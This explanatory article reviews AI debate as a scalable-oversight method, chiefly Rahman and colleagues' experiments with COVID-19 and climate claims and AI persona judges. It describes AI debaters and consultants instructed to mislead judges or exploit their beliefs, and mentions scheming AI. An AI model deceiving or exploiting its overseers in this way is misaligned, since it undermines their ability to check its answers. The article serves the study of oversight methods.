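# AI debate on controversial claims: testing debate against judges' prior beliefs

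## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the experiments before 2025

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of supervision methods that keep working as AI systems overtake their supervisors. Most early tests of debate used questions on which the judges had no opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead tested it with judges who already held firm views about COVID-19.

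### The supervision problem and the 2018 proposal

Developers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. This method depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which they sometimes can't. For example, the program AlphaZero plays Go at a superhuman level. An amateur rating one of its moves can only judge how good it looks, so a system trained on such ratings would learn to make moves that look good to amateurs.

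*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a way for an amateur to judge a move suggested by AlphaZero. A second copy of AlphaZero gives the strongest reply to the move, the first copy answers that, and the two play to the end. The amateur still can't evaluate any single move but can count the final score. The paper proposed doing the same with arguments in plain language.

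In the simplest version of debate, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the agents only for winning, and only one can win. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to know anything about passports beforehand, and nobody had to list every consideration for and against both places. If each debater makes its best available argument at every turn, the debate they have is evidence about how other lines of argument would have gone.

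Irving and colleagues supported this intuition with a result from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H that returns true or false stands in for the human judge. On its own, H can settle a question q only by computing H(q), which covers the class of problems called P. If an AI system can give H a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "is there an x that checks out?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can answer x with a counterargument y, H can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning "is there an argument x that survives every reply y?" Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

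One example is counting the primes below an enormous number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob names that half and she has to split it again. They continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

This theorem assumes perfect players and a judge that is an algorithm, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. With human judges, debate relies on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Whether that holds for a given kind of question has to be tested by experiment. In their own toy experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. Given random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly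 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit.

### Why a judge's beliefs matter

Judges have prior beliefs about a question, and a debater rewarded only for winning has an incentive to exploit them. If agreeing with judges wins more debates than correcting them, training will produce debaters that agree with judges. Irving and colleagues list this first among their reasons to worry about debate. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, in which case even a good rebuttal may fail. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias: people rate an argument more by whether it fits what they already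 believe than by whether its logic holds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use the newer term judge hacking for AI systems learning to exploit such weaknesses, and still consider it an open problem.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that debate would amplify judges' strengths or weaknesses. Judges who are biased but willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could reach better answers than they would alone, while judges who welcome any evidence for what they already think would reward debaters for supplying it and reach worse answers. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

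Irving and Askell thought social scientists should test whether honesty wins debates, and that they could start before AI improved. They proposed experiments with people as the judge and both debaters, because language models in 2019 could not hold a real debate. One debater would argue for the truth and the other for a falsehood, and the experimenters would see whether honesty was the winning strategy. A good test question has to meet competing requirements. The experimenters must know the true answer but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, yet the judge needs some facts to check. Tone of voice or a long pause must not give the liar away.

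Irving and Askell considered it useful, but optional, for questions to touch a known bias. For example, they suggested debating whether an employer should call back a job applicant, using résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or African American. They also wanted to know how well people judge debates without training, whether experimenters can identify or train better judges, whether skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. In one of their own informal trials, a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. They let the judge ask questions in the next trial.

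### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Tests of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. In the standard form, assigned-side consultancy, the experimenters choose the adviser's answer at random, so it is right half the time.

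Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert deals with a single source that may be wrong. If raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by instructing the adviser to mislead the judge in half the sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar structure in everyday use of AI, where one model gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

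Assigned-side consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, whereas a real model may be right much more often. Some researchers therefore also test chosen-side consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Debate can also be compared with the judge's accuracy without AI help, which is often a harder baseline to beat.

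### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a debater on the wrong side could build long, complicated chains of argument to which the honest debater had no short, simple answer, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024).

The next results were discouraging too. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers produced one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, each with short quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with only 90 seconds to look at the material. The quotations helped them, but adding the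 arguments did not. They did best when they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments, and worst with the story alone.

Perhaps one round was too few, since neither writer could answer the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them five minutes for each judgment, and allowed them to abstain. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

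Michael and colleagues used the same set of questions under different conditions and got a better result. Their judges never saw the story, only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred (p = 0.04). Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2022 results to their longer debates, the fully hidden story and the judge's chance to ask questions.

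The comparison between debate and consultancy was imperfect because the team introduced consultancy only in June, during a data collection that ran from February to August, and the mix of debaters changed along the way. The judges' errors are still informative. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilled consultant would make this problem worse. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of evidence in the story, which a better debater might have done.

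Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from judges and verified quotations, but used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. It drafted sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, 54% with assigned-side consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges reached 88%, 78% and 60%, respectively. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

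The finding that matters most for training is that AI judges became more accurate as Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as they made consultants more persuasive. This is what Irving and colleagues had hoped for, though it was shown on one kind of question and under favorable conditions. The human judges were the 21 of 30 recruits who remained after training and a selection test. The verified quotations were also important because without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledged, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different plot.

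Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the result would hold for other kinds of question. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debater, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. Debate beat assigned-side consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues called this a weak baseline. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate had mixed results. Where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate helped all but the weakest judge. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

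Their test of chosen-side consultancy shows why. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 84%, compared with 50% for always believing a consultant whose side was assigned. But judges found the consultant about equally convincing when it was wrong. When one debater chose its side and an opponent argued back, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Which protocol gives higher accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI choosing its side is right. On the hidden-text tasks, where the consultant was right 88% of the time, chosen-side consultancy was more accurate.

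A team at New York University wanted a wider gap in expertise than a hidden story provides. They asked five people with no programming experience to decide which of two outputs a program would produce. The judges could use a search engine and had help from either two AI debaters or one consultant. After two pilots of 20 sessions each, the team dropped the project in that form. On easy questions, they couldn't get models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for the wrong answer; one consultant defended a false output by appealing to the code's "metaphorical" sense. On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. The judges did so well even with a single consultant that the experiment no longer resembled a layperson facing a skilled deceiver, and the team did not count the outcome as evidence against debate.

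None of these experiments used judges with a stake in the answer. Michael and colleagues deliberately asked about obscure fiction so that judges could not know the answers in advance, and in 91% of their debates the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%, close to having no opinion. Even so, in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had exploited the judge's false intuition. Michael and colleagues noted that they had not tested the effects of strong existing views or confirmation bias, and warned that debate might work differently on political or ideologically charged questions. Rahman and colleagues, who knew of no systematic study of judges with opposing beliefs, recruited people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who doubted it.

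## The COVID-19 experiment with human judges

Salman Rahman of the University of California, Los Angeles, led the study with thirteen co-authors. One of them, Julian Michael, had led the 2023 study that introduced consultancy. The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025, and the June abstract also appears on the website of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. In October they revised the paper for another conference, NeurIPS 2025, and the abstract there also covers claims about climate change. The main COVID-19 figures are the same in both abstracts.

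### How the experiment worked

The claims came from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 1,504 claims for testing automatic fact-checkers. The claims were based on news articles from outlets such as the New York Times and the BBC that cited scientific papers. Annotators copied or wrote a claim that the cited paper supported, then changed its substance to make a false counterpart. For example, they turned a claim that cloth masks protect much less well than medical masks into a claim that the two work equally well.

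Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check claims against six criteria. Two of the criteria were that the false version was plausible and that people's existing beliefs could affect their answers. A further selection by hand left 121 claims, including "Hydroxychloroquine is consistently effective in improving the prognosis of patients hospitalized with COVID-19" and "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19."

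To find judges, the team surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, and kept 68. Half were mainstream judges, whose general prior beliefs about COVID-19 agreed with the scientific consensus. The other half were skeptical judges, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge received up to fifteen claims related to the survey questions.

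GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant. For each claim, the team gave it web sources to cite, with factual sources supporting the true answer and misinformation supporting the false one. The judges couldn't consult these sources and had to rely on the arguments. In both protocols, GPT-4o's instructions described winning as "the primary objective, not absolute honesty." It had no information about the judges' beliefs.

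Each session began with an initial judgment, in which the judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds followed. In each round of a debate, both debaters made an argument and the judge replied with questions or comments. In consultancies, the consultant argued for an assigned side. Afterwards the judge answered again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the decision. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, and the team kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

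In one sample consultancy, a skeptical judge was 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus. GPT-4o, assigned to argue that the claim was false, mentioned a suspected case of transmission in a restaurant in Guangzhou, China, but blamed the direction of the airflow rather than the air conditioning. The judge asked why an infected person's air conditioner wouldn't contain droplets, and later whether air conditioners recirculate air. GPT-4o admitted that they can, but replied that studies finding genetic material from the virus in ventilation systems had not linked it to any infections. The judge welcomed this, commented that the spread of COVID was overrated, and finished 100% confident that the claim was false. GPT-4o had mostly argued about whether air conditioning spreads infection, when the claim was only that it carries droplets.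 The judge's question about recirculation nearly exposed this switch, which an opponent could have pointed out in a debate.

### Accuracy and confidence

The table shows how often the judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were right before and after hearing from the AI. The last column compares final accuracy under the two protocols.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
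| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The overall and mainstream gaps are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The abstract also lists the skeptical gap among the benefits of debate, but that gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

Rahman and colleagues also split the sessions by judges' initial confidence, and found that debate's accuracy lead over consultancy was smallest among the most confident judges. When initial confidence was 40 or lower, final accuracy was 76.7% with debate and 56.4% with consultancy. It was 66.7% and 56.3% for moderate confidence, and 70.7% and 63.4% for confidence above 70.

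Those confident judges matter most for whether debate can overcome strong beliefs. When they started out wrong, debate corrected them 33.3% of the time and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Debate did clearly better when they started out right, with 13.1% ending up wrong after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy.

The team used the Brier score to measure whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy. It is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

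Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges were slightly worse than that before the AI said anything and slightly better after a debate. Their score after debate was still not very good, since a judge who was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would score 0.21. Consultancy left judges much too confident. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20 points more confident after a consultancy, compared with about 10 points after a debate.

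The Brier scores should be read with some caution because judges didn't always use the confidence scale as a probability. One judge marked a claim true with a confidence of 20. Read literally, this means the judge thought the claim had an 80% chance of being false, but more likely the judge was just unsure. Both protocols used the same scale, though, so this misuse probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

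The team also had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the arguments for their use of persuasion strategies, using a list from earlier research on talking people out of conspiracy theories. The most common strategy was presenting conflicting evidence, which the raters found in about 67% of debates and in 43% to 56% of consultancies, depending on the judge's beliefs and whether the consultant was right. Encouraging critical thinking and offering alternative explanations came next. Appeals to empathy, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare.

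Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that debate encourages reasoning from evidence. But they had told the debaters that evidence quality was crucial and given them sources to cite, so the result may reflect the instructions as much as the protocol. The two AI raters also agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.68. And a debater arguing for a falsehood can use conflicting evidence just as an honest one can.

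### Where the gap comes from

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups of judges. The gap between debate and consultancy is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Their 15.2-point gap consists of a 6.9-point gain under debate, a 7.5-point loss under consultancy, and a 0.8-point difference in initial accuracy. Skeptical judges gained 7.0 points under debate and 5.0 under consultancy, which accounts for 2.0 points of their 4.7-point gap. The other 2.7 points were already there before the AI made any arguments.

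Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy because they abandoned fewer correct answers, not because they corrected more mistakes. They changed a wrong initial judgment to a right final one (a correction) in 15.5% of debates and 15.4% of consultancies. They changed a right judgment to a wrong one (a harmful reversal) in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues report accuracy separately by whether the consultant agreed with the judge and whether the consultant was right. They do not give the following breakdown, but it can be calculated from their session counts. In 46 of the 52 harmful reversals among mainstream judges in consultancy, the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In the other six, the judge gave up a correct answer even though the consultant agreed with it.

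When the sessions are added up in the same way, judges were right in about 84% of those with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. Mainstream and skeptical judges did about equally well with a correct consultant (86% and 82%). With a wrong consultant, mainstream judges were right 29% of the time and skeptical judges 47%.

One explanation is that mainstream judges trusted the AI more. They finished on the consultant's side in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for skeptical judges. That trust lowers accuracy when the experimenters have made the consultant wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues instead write that judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. Their counts don't fit this well, because judges switched to such a consultant's answer about 60% of the time. They switched in 75% of these sessions when the consultant was right and 51% when it was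 wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but not reliably.

These totals also give a rough estimate of how often a consultant would have to be right to match debate. If it were right in a fraction p of sessions, judges' accuracy would be about 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p). This equals debate's 70.1% when p is about 0.70, and is higher for any larger p. In Kenton and colleagues' study, a consultant that chose which side to argue was right on 84% of text questions with nothing hidden. At that rate, the formula gives judges an accuracy of about 76%.

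The estimate assumes that judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way. They would probably trust it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Its mistakes might also be harder to spot than those of a consultant told to defend a falsehood. The human study of COVID-19 claims had no chosen-side consultancy, so it can't establish how judges would respond to such an adviser. It shows that debate protects judges from an adviser that is wrong half the time, but not that debate is the better way to get advice from AI.

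### Problems with the comparison

All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The team then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better group on average, and they had already practiced questioning an AI system about COVID-19 claims. Because the team did not assign judges to the two protocols at random, either difference could have raised debate's score.

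Initial accuracy was similar, at 63.2% before debates and 61.4% before consultancies, so the chosen judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But the team had selected them for how they dealt with an adviser's arguments, which initial accuracy doesn't measure. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with only their own consultancies would remove the selection problem, but not the effect of practice. Carro and colleagues later avoided carry-over between debates by giving each participant only one.

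The statistics also somewhat overstate the strength of the results. The test showing that mainstream judges had fewer harmful reversals under debate treats 459 sessions as independent, though at most 34 people took part. Someone who is easily persuaded in one session is likely to be easily persuaded in the next. The gap in harmful reversals is large and may well survive a stricter test, but the true p-value is probably higher than the published one.

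Rahman and colleagues accounted for repeated sessions by the same judge when they tested whether beliefs changed the effect of the protocol. Mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times those of skeptical judges in consultancy and 1.10 times in debate. The second ratio was 1.55 times the first (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). The interval includes 1, the value that would mean beliefs mattered equally under both protocols. So although the abstract emphasizes that debate helped mainstream judges most, the data don't establish that its advantage differed between the two groups.

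Another problem with treating this as a test of biased judges is that the judges' strong beliefs about COVID-19 mostly didn't answer the questions. Before hearing any arguments, skeptical judges were right about 61% of the time, only slightly less often than mainstream judges, at about 64%. This is partly because of how Wang and colleagues made the claims, many of which depend on a detail from one scientific paper. Someone's opinion of vaccines is little help in judging whether men or women produce more antibodies, and even a firm belief that masks work doesn't settle whether cloth masks are as good as surgical ones. Some claims, such as the one about hydroxychloroquine, are closer to what people actually argued over.

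Some of the official answers are also debatable, because Wang and colleagues checked each claim against a paper cited in the news story rather than against all the research. In one sample debate, the claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, and the official answer was false. The debater arguing for true cited a British study in which 43% of male donors had plasma rich in antibodies, compared with 29% of female donors. The other debater accepted that men may produce more at first, but argued that their levels fall faster. A skeptical judge who had leaned toward false switched to true, objecting that the second debater had changed the subject and conceded the point. Wang and colleagues count this as a harmful reversal, although the judge's decision was reasonable given the arguments presented.

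The experiment also lacked a group that read the evidence for both sides without a debate. Judges in a debate saw arguments and sources for both answers, while judges in a consultancy saw only one side. The improvement might have come from the debaters challenging each other, or simply from judges having both sets of evidence. Parrish and colleagues' results with quotations alone make the second explanation plausible. If a plain list of evidence for each side worked as well, it would take much less work than a debate.

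The debater on the wrong side may also have had less evidence to use, because the team found factual sources easily but often had to search unreliable websites for misinformation. No one had trained GPT-4o to win debates or given it information about the judge's beliefs, so the experiment is a mild test of Irving and colleagues' worry that debaters would exploit those beliefs.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their judges were English speakers in the United States and weren't representative of the country's population. The questions had true-or-false answers, so the study didn't cover satire, propaganda or manipulated content. They didn't test human judges with debaters who knew the judges' backgrounds and beliefs, though they did test AI judges this way. They caution that debate may work differently outside a controlled experiment, and that it's unclear how far the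 findings apply to other subjects and tasks.

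## The climate experiment and the AI judges

The COVID-19 experiment compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time. For the October 2025 version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added an experiment on climate change with human judges and a much more reliable adviser. In a separate study, they replaced the human judges with AI models and told some of them to answer as particular people from the COVID-19 experiment.

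### A consultant that chooses its side

The team screened 1,000 people to find judges with mainstream or skeptical views. In this experiment's consultancies, the AI chose which answer to argue for, and it chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Judges were still 3.8 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The abstract says debate beat consultancy by 4–10%, a range that runs from this result, rounded up, to the 10.1-point gap on COVID-19 claims.

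It is harder for debate to outperform a consultant in the climate experiment. Much of debate's lead on COVID-19 claims came from mainstream judges giving up correct answers after hearing a wrong consultant. The climate consultant is wrong on only 7.5% of claims, so judges have far fewer chances to make that mistake. Debate is also at a disadvantage when the AI is usually right, because it always adds an opponent, which argues against a correct answer on most claims. In Kenton and colleagues' study, a consultant almost as reliable as the climate one beat debate on the hidden-text tasks.

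But a judge who ignored the arguments and adopted the consultant's answer would have scored 92.5%. To beat that with debate, which added 3.8 points, judges would have needed more than 88.7% accuracy with consultancy. The COVID-19 results suggest that this is unlikely. Those judges were right 84% of the time with a correct consultant and 37% of the time with a wrong one, so a consultant that was right 92.5% of the time would bring them to about 80%. Debate would raise that to about 84%. Climate claims may be easier to judge than COVID-19 claims, but they would have to be a lot easier for judges to exceed 92.5%.

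A lead of 3.8 points would also take a large experiment to confirm. At around 80% accuracy, a gap of that size would need about 800 sessions under each protocol to be statistically significant, even if every session were independent, and the COVID-19 experiment had 448.

In an online discussion of their study, Kenton and colleagues addressed whether a judge is needed when trusting the AI works so well. They agreed that the consultant's own accuracy is the right measure of its performance. They reported the judge's accuracy because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would get if developers trained it on the judge's decisions. A judge who always agrees also approves the 7.5% of answers that are wrong, so training on those approvals would not correct them. Such a judge also wouldn't notice if a later version of the AI began to mislead people. For someone who just wants to know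 whether a claim about the climate is true, though, believing a reliable AI is quicker than holding a debate and probably more accurate.

*Open consultancy*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that chosen-side consultancy should replace the assigned-side version as the standard baseline. Its author considers the chosen-side version simpler than debate and sometimes more effective, even if the AI knows more than the judge and is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). This depends on developers training the AI to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. An AI trained that way would choose whichever side it could argue best, which helps the judge only if the truth is usually easier to argue for.

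It is less certain that an AI trained to convince judges would argue for the truth when those judges have strong beliefs. A judge who doubts that humans are warming the planet may be most convinced by an answer that fits those doubts. Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for the answer it preferred, so we can't infer from its 92.5% how often an AI trained to convince skeptics would choose the truth.

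### AI judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues also repeated the COVID-19 experiment with AI judges. Some were persona judges, copies of GPT-4o told to answer as one of the human judges. Each persona included that person's age, gender, income, ethnicity, education, religion, politics and the kind of place where they grew up. It also included their yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19, such as whether the virus was man-made and whether masks provide real protection.

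In one version, the debaters knew nothing about the judge, as in the human experiment, while in the other they saw the judge's persona. Consultants in the second version had instructions to keep the persona in mind and "use it to your advantage." The team also tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, as judges with no persona. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant throughout.

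| Judge | Did the debaters know the judge's background? | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with persona | Yes | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with persona | No | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | No | 70.7% |
| Humans | No | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, plain | No | 69.8% |

Both kinds of persona judge were significantly more accurate than the humans (p < 0.01), while the plain AI judges did about as well as the humans. The abstract compares the humans' 70.1% accuracy with the 78.5% accuracy of persona judges whose debaters knew the judges' backgrounds. The fairer comparison is with the 77.3% accuracy of persona judges whose debaters lacked that information, because the humans' debaters didn't have it either.

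Every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. The gap was largest for Qwen, at 19.0 points, which puts its accuracy with consultancy at 51.7%. That is close to the 50% it would get by always agreeing with the consultant, so Qwen probably accepted almost anything the consultant said. Since the other gaps were smaller, persona judges must have scored at least 58% with consultancy, and plain GPT-4o at least 50%. Human judges scored 60.0%.

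Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges are especially promising when the debaters adapt to them, but their evidence is a difference of 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The result is still mildly reassuring for those who worry that debaters will exploit a judge's beliefs, since telling the debaters what the judges believed did not make the judges less accurate. However, both debaters had this information, so the honest one could use it too. An AI model playing a vaccine skeptic also may not be persuaded by the same arguments as a real one.

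It's unclear why the personas raised accuracy at all. Half of the human judges were skeptics, so many of the personas contained beliefs that contradict the scientific consensus. Rahman and colleagues suggest that human-like personas make a model better at recognizing which arguments are factual. Another possible explanation is that some of the thirteen survey questions are close to the claims. One asks whether hydroxychloroquine is an effective treatment, and one of the claims is that it consistently helps hospitalized patients. A persona containing the answer "no" nearly gives the model the correct judgment of that claim, though a "yes" would mislead it. Every persona contained both demographic details and survey answers, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Testing personas with only one or the other would help to settle this.

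### Do persona judges resemble the people they imitate?

Researchers might use persona judges as cheap substitutes for human participants, in which case the judges need to make the same decisions as those people, including the same mistakes. Developers might instead use them to supervise other AI systems, where they only need to be right. These goals conflict here, because a perfect imitation of the human judges would have scored 70.1% after debate. A persona judge that scores 77% or 78% must decide some claims differently from the people it imitates.

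The team gave the AI judges the same claims and protocol as the human judge and counted how often their verdicts matched the human's.

| Protocol and human judges | Agreement with plain GPT-4o | Agreement with persona judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Debate, mainstream | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Debate, skeptical | 70.4% | 64.8% |
| Consultancy, all | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 53.7% | 67.4% |
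| Consultancy, skeptical | 50.7% | 62.0% |

After debates, the personas made no improvement overall. They moved the model slightly closer to mainstream judges but further from skeptical ones, whose views are presumably the hardest for a model to imitate without help.

Rahman and colleagues compare these rates with 50%, the agreement expected from coin flips. That baseline is too low, because two judges who are both usually right will often agree for that reason alone. On a true-or-false claim, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If a persona judge is right 78.5% of the time and a human 70.1%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 61% of the time (0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299). The same calculation for plain GPT-4o gives about 58%.

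Persona judges agreed with their human counterparts about 5 points more often than unrelated judges would, compared with 10 points for plain GPT-4o. Even this may overstate the resemblance, since all kinds of judges tend to get the easier claims right. After debate, the personas made the model more accurate but did not make its judgments more like those of the people it was imitating.

In consultancy, the personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human judges by 12.5 points, but they may have done so just by making it more trusting. Rahman and colleagues infer that a model needs a persona to predict how people respond to a single adviser. However, a program that always took the consultant's side would have matched the human judges in 78% of mainstream sessions and 67% of skeptical ones, beating the persona judges in both groups.

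### Could AI judges supervise stronger models?

Rahman and colleagues' abstract presents the persona judges' accuracy as a sign of "their potential for supervising frontier AI models," meaning the most capable ones. In the persona experiments, however, GPT-4o judged arguments by GPT-4o, so the judge was as capable as the debaters except that it couldn't see their web sources.

The AI judge may also have known many of the answers already, since its training data may well have included the news stories behind the claims. A judge that knows the answer only has to choose the debater who agrees with it, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether the debate helped. Carro and colleagues later tried to limit this problem by telling their AI judges to use only an assigned belief and the arguments, not general knowledge.

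Measuring what debate added requires asking the same judge about the same claims without any arguments, as the human experiment did with its initial judgments. The comparison of persona judges with humans and plain models lacks this baseline because it covers only debate and consultancy. In an appendix, however, Rahman and colleagues compare plain GPT-4o and Qwen with the same models' unaided answers. They write that debate "sometimes" raised Qwen's accuracy above that baseline, which implies that it often didn't, and they describe no such gain for GPT-4o. Kenton and colleagues' earlier results for Gemini Pro 1.5 were similarly discouraging.

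Qwen judging GPT-4o is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for, because Qwen was the weaker model. It was barely more accurate than chance when a single GPT-4o advised it, but it matched the human judges and GPT-4o itself when two copies of GPT-4o debated. This is better evidence for debate than the persona judges' higher score, although the single adviser was again assigned a side to argue.

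The appendix also covers tests on COVID-19 and climate claims in which the two models took turns as advisers as well as judges. A correct consultant raised the judges' accuracy, and a wrong one sharply lowered it. GPT-4o did better with the stronger model as its consultant than with the weaker one, while Qwen was swayed equally by both. Accuracy was steadier with debate, but it rose less than with a correct consultant.

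GPT-4o's accuracy in debates also depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. Qwen was less sensitive to the order. Speaking order has nothing to do with who is right, so this sensitivity is a flaw in the judge. Holding each debate in both orders and combining the verdicts would reduce its effect.

The climate claims came from Climate-FEVER, a public collection of real-world statements about climate change. The team selected 184 of them and counted 146 as true and 37 as false, which leaves one unaccounted for. Because about four fifths were true, a judge that always answered "true" would have an overall accuracy of almost 80%. A judge that recognized 85% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones would have about the same overall accuracy, even though it would be far more useful for catching misinformation. Averaging each judge's accuracy on true claims and on false claims would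 show the difference, giving the first judge 50% and the second 72.5%. The COVID-19 experiment avoided this problem by balancing true and false claims.

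## Later tests of debate against prior beliefs

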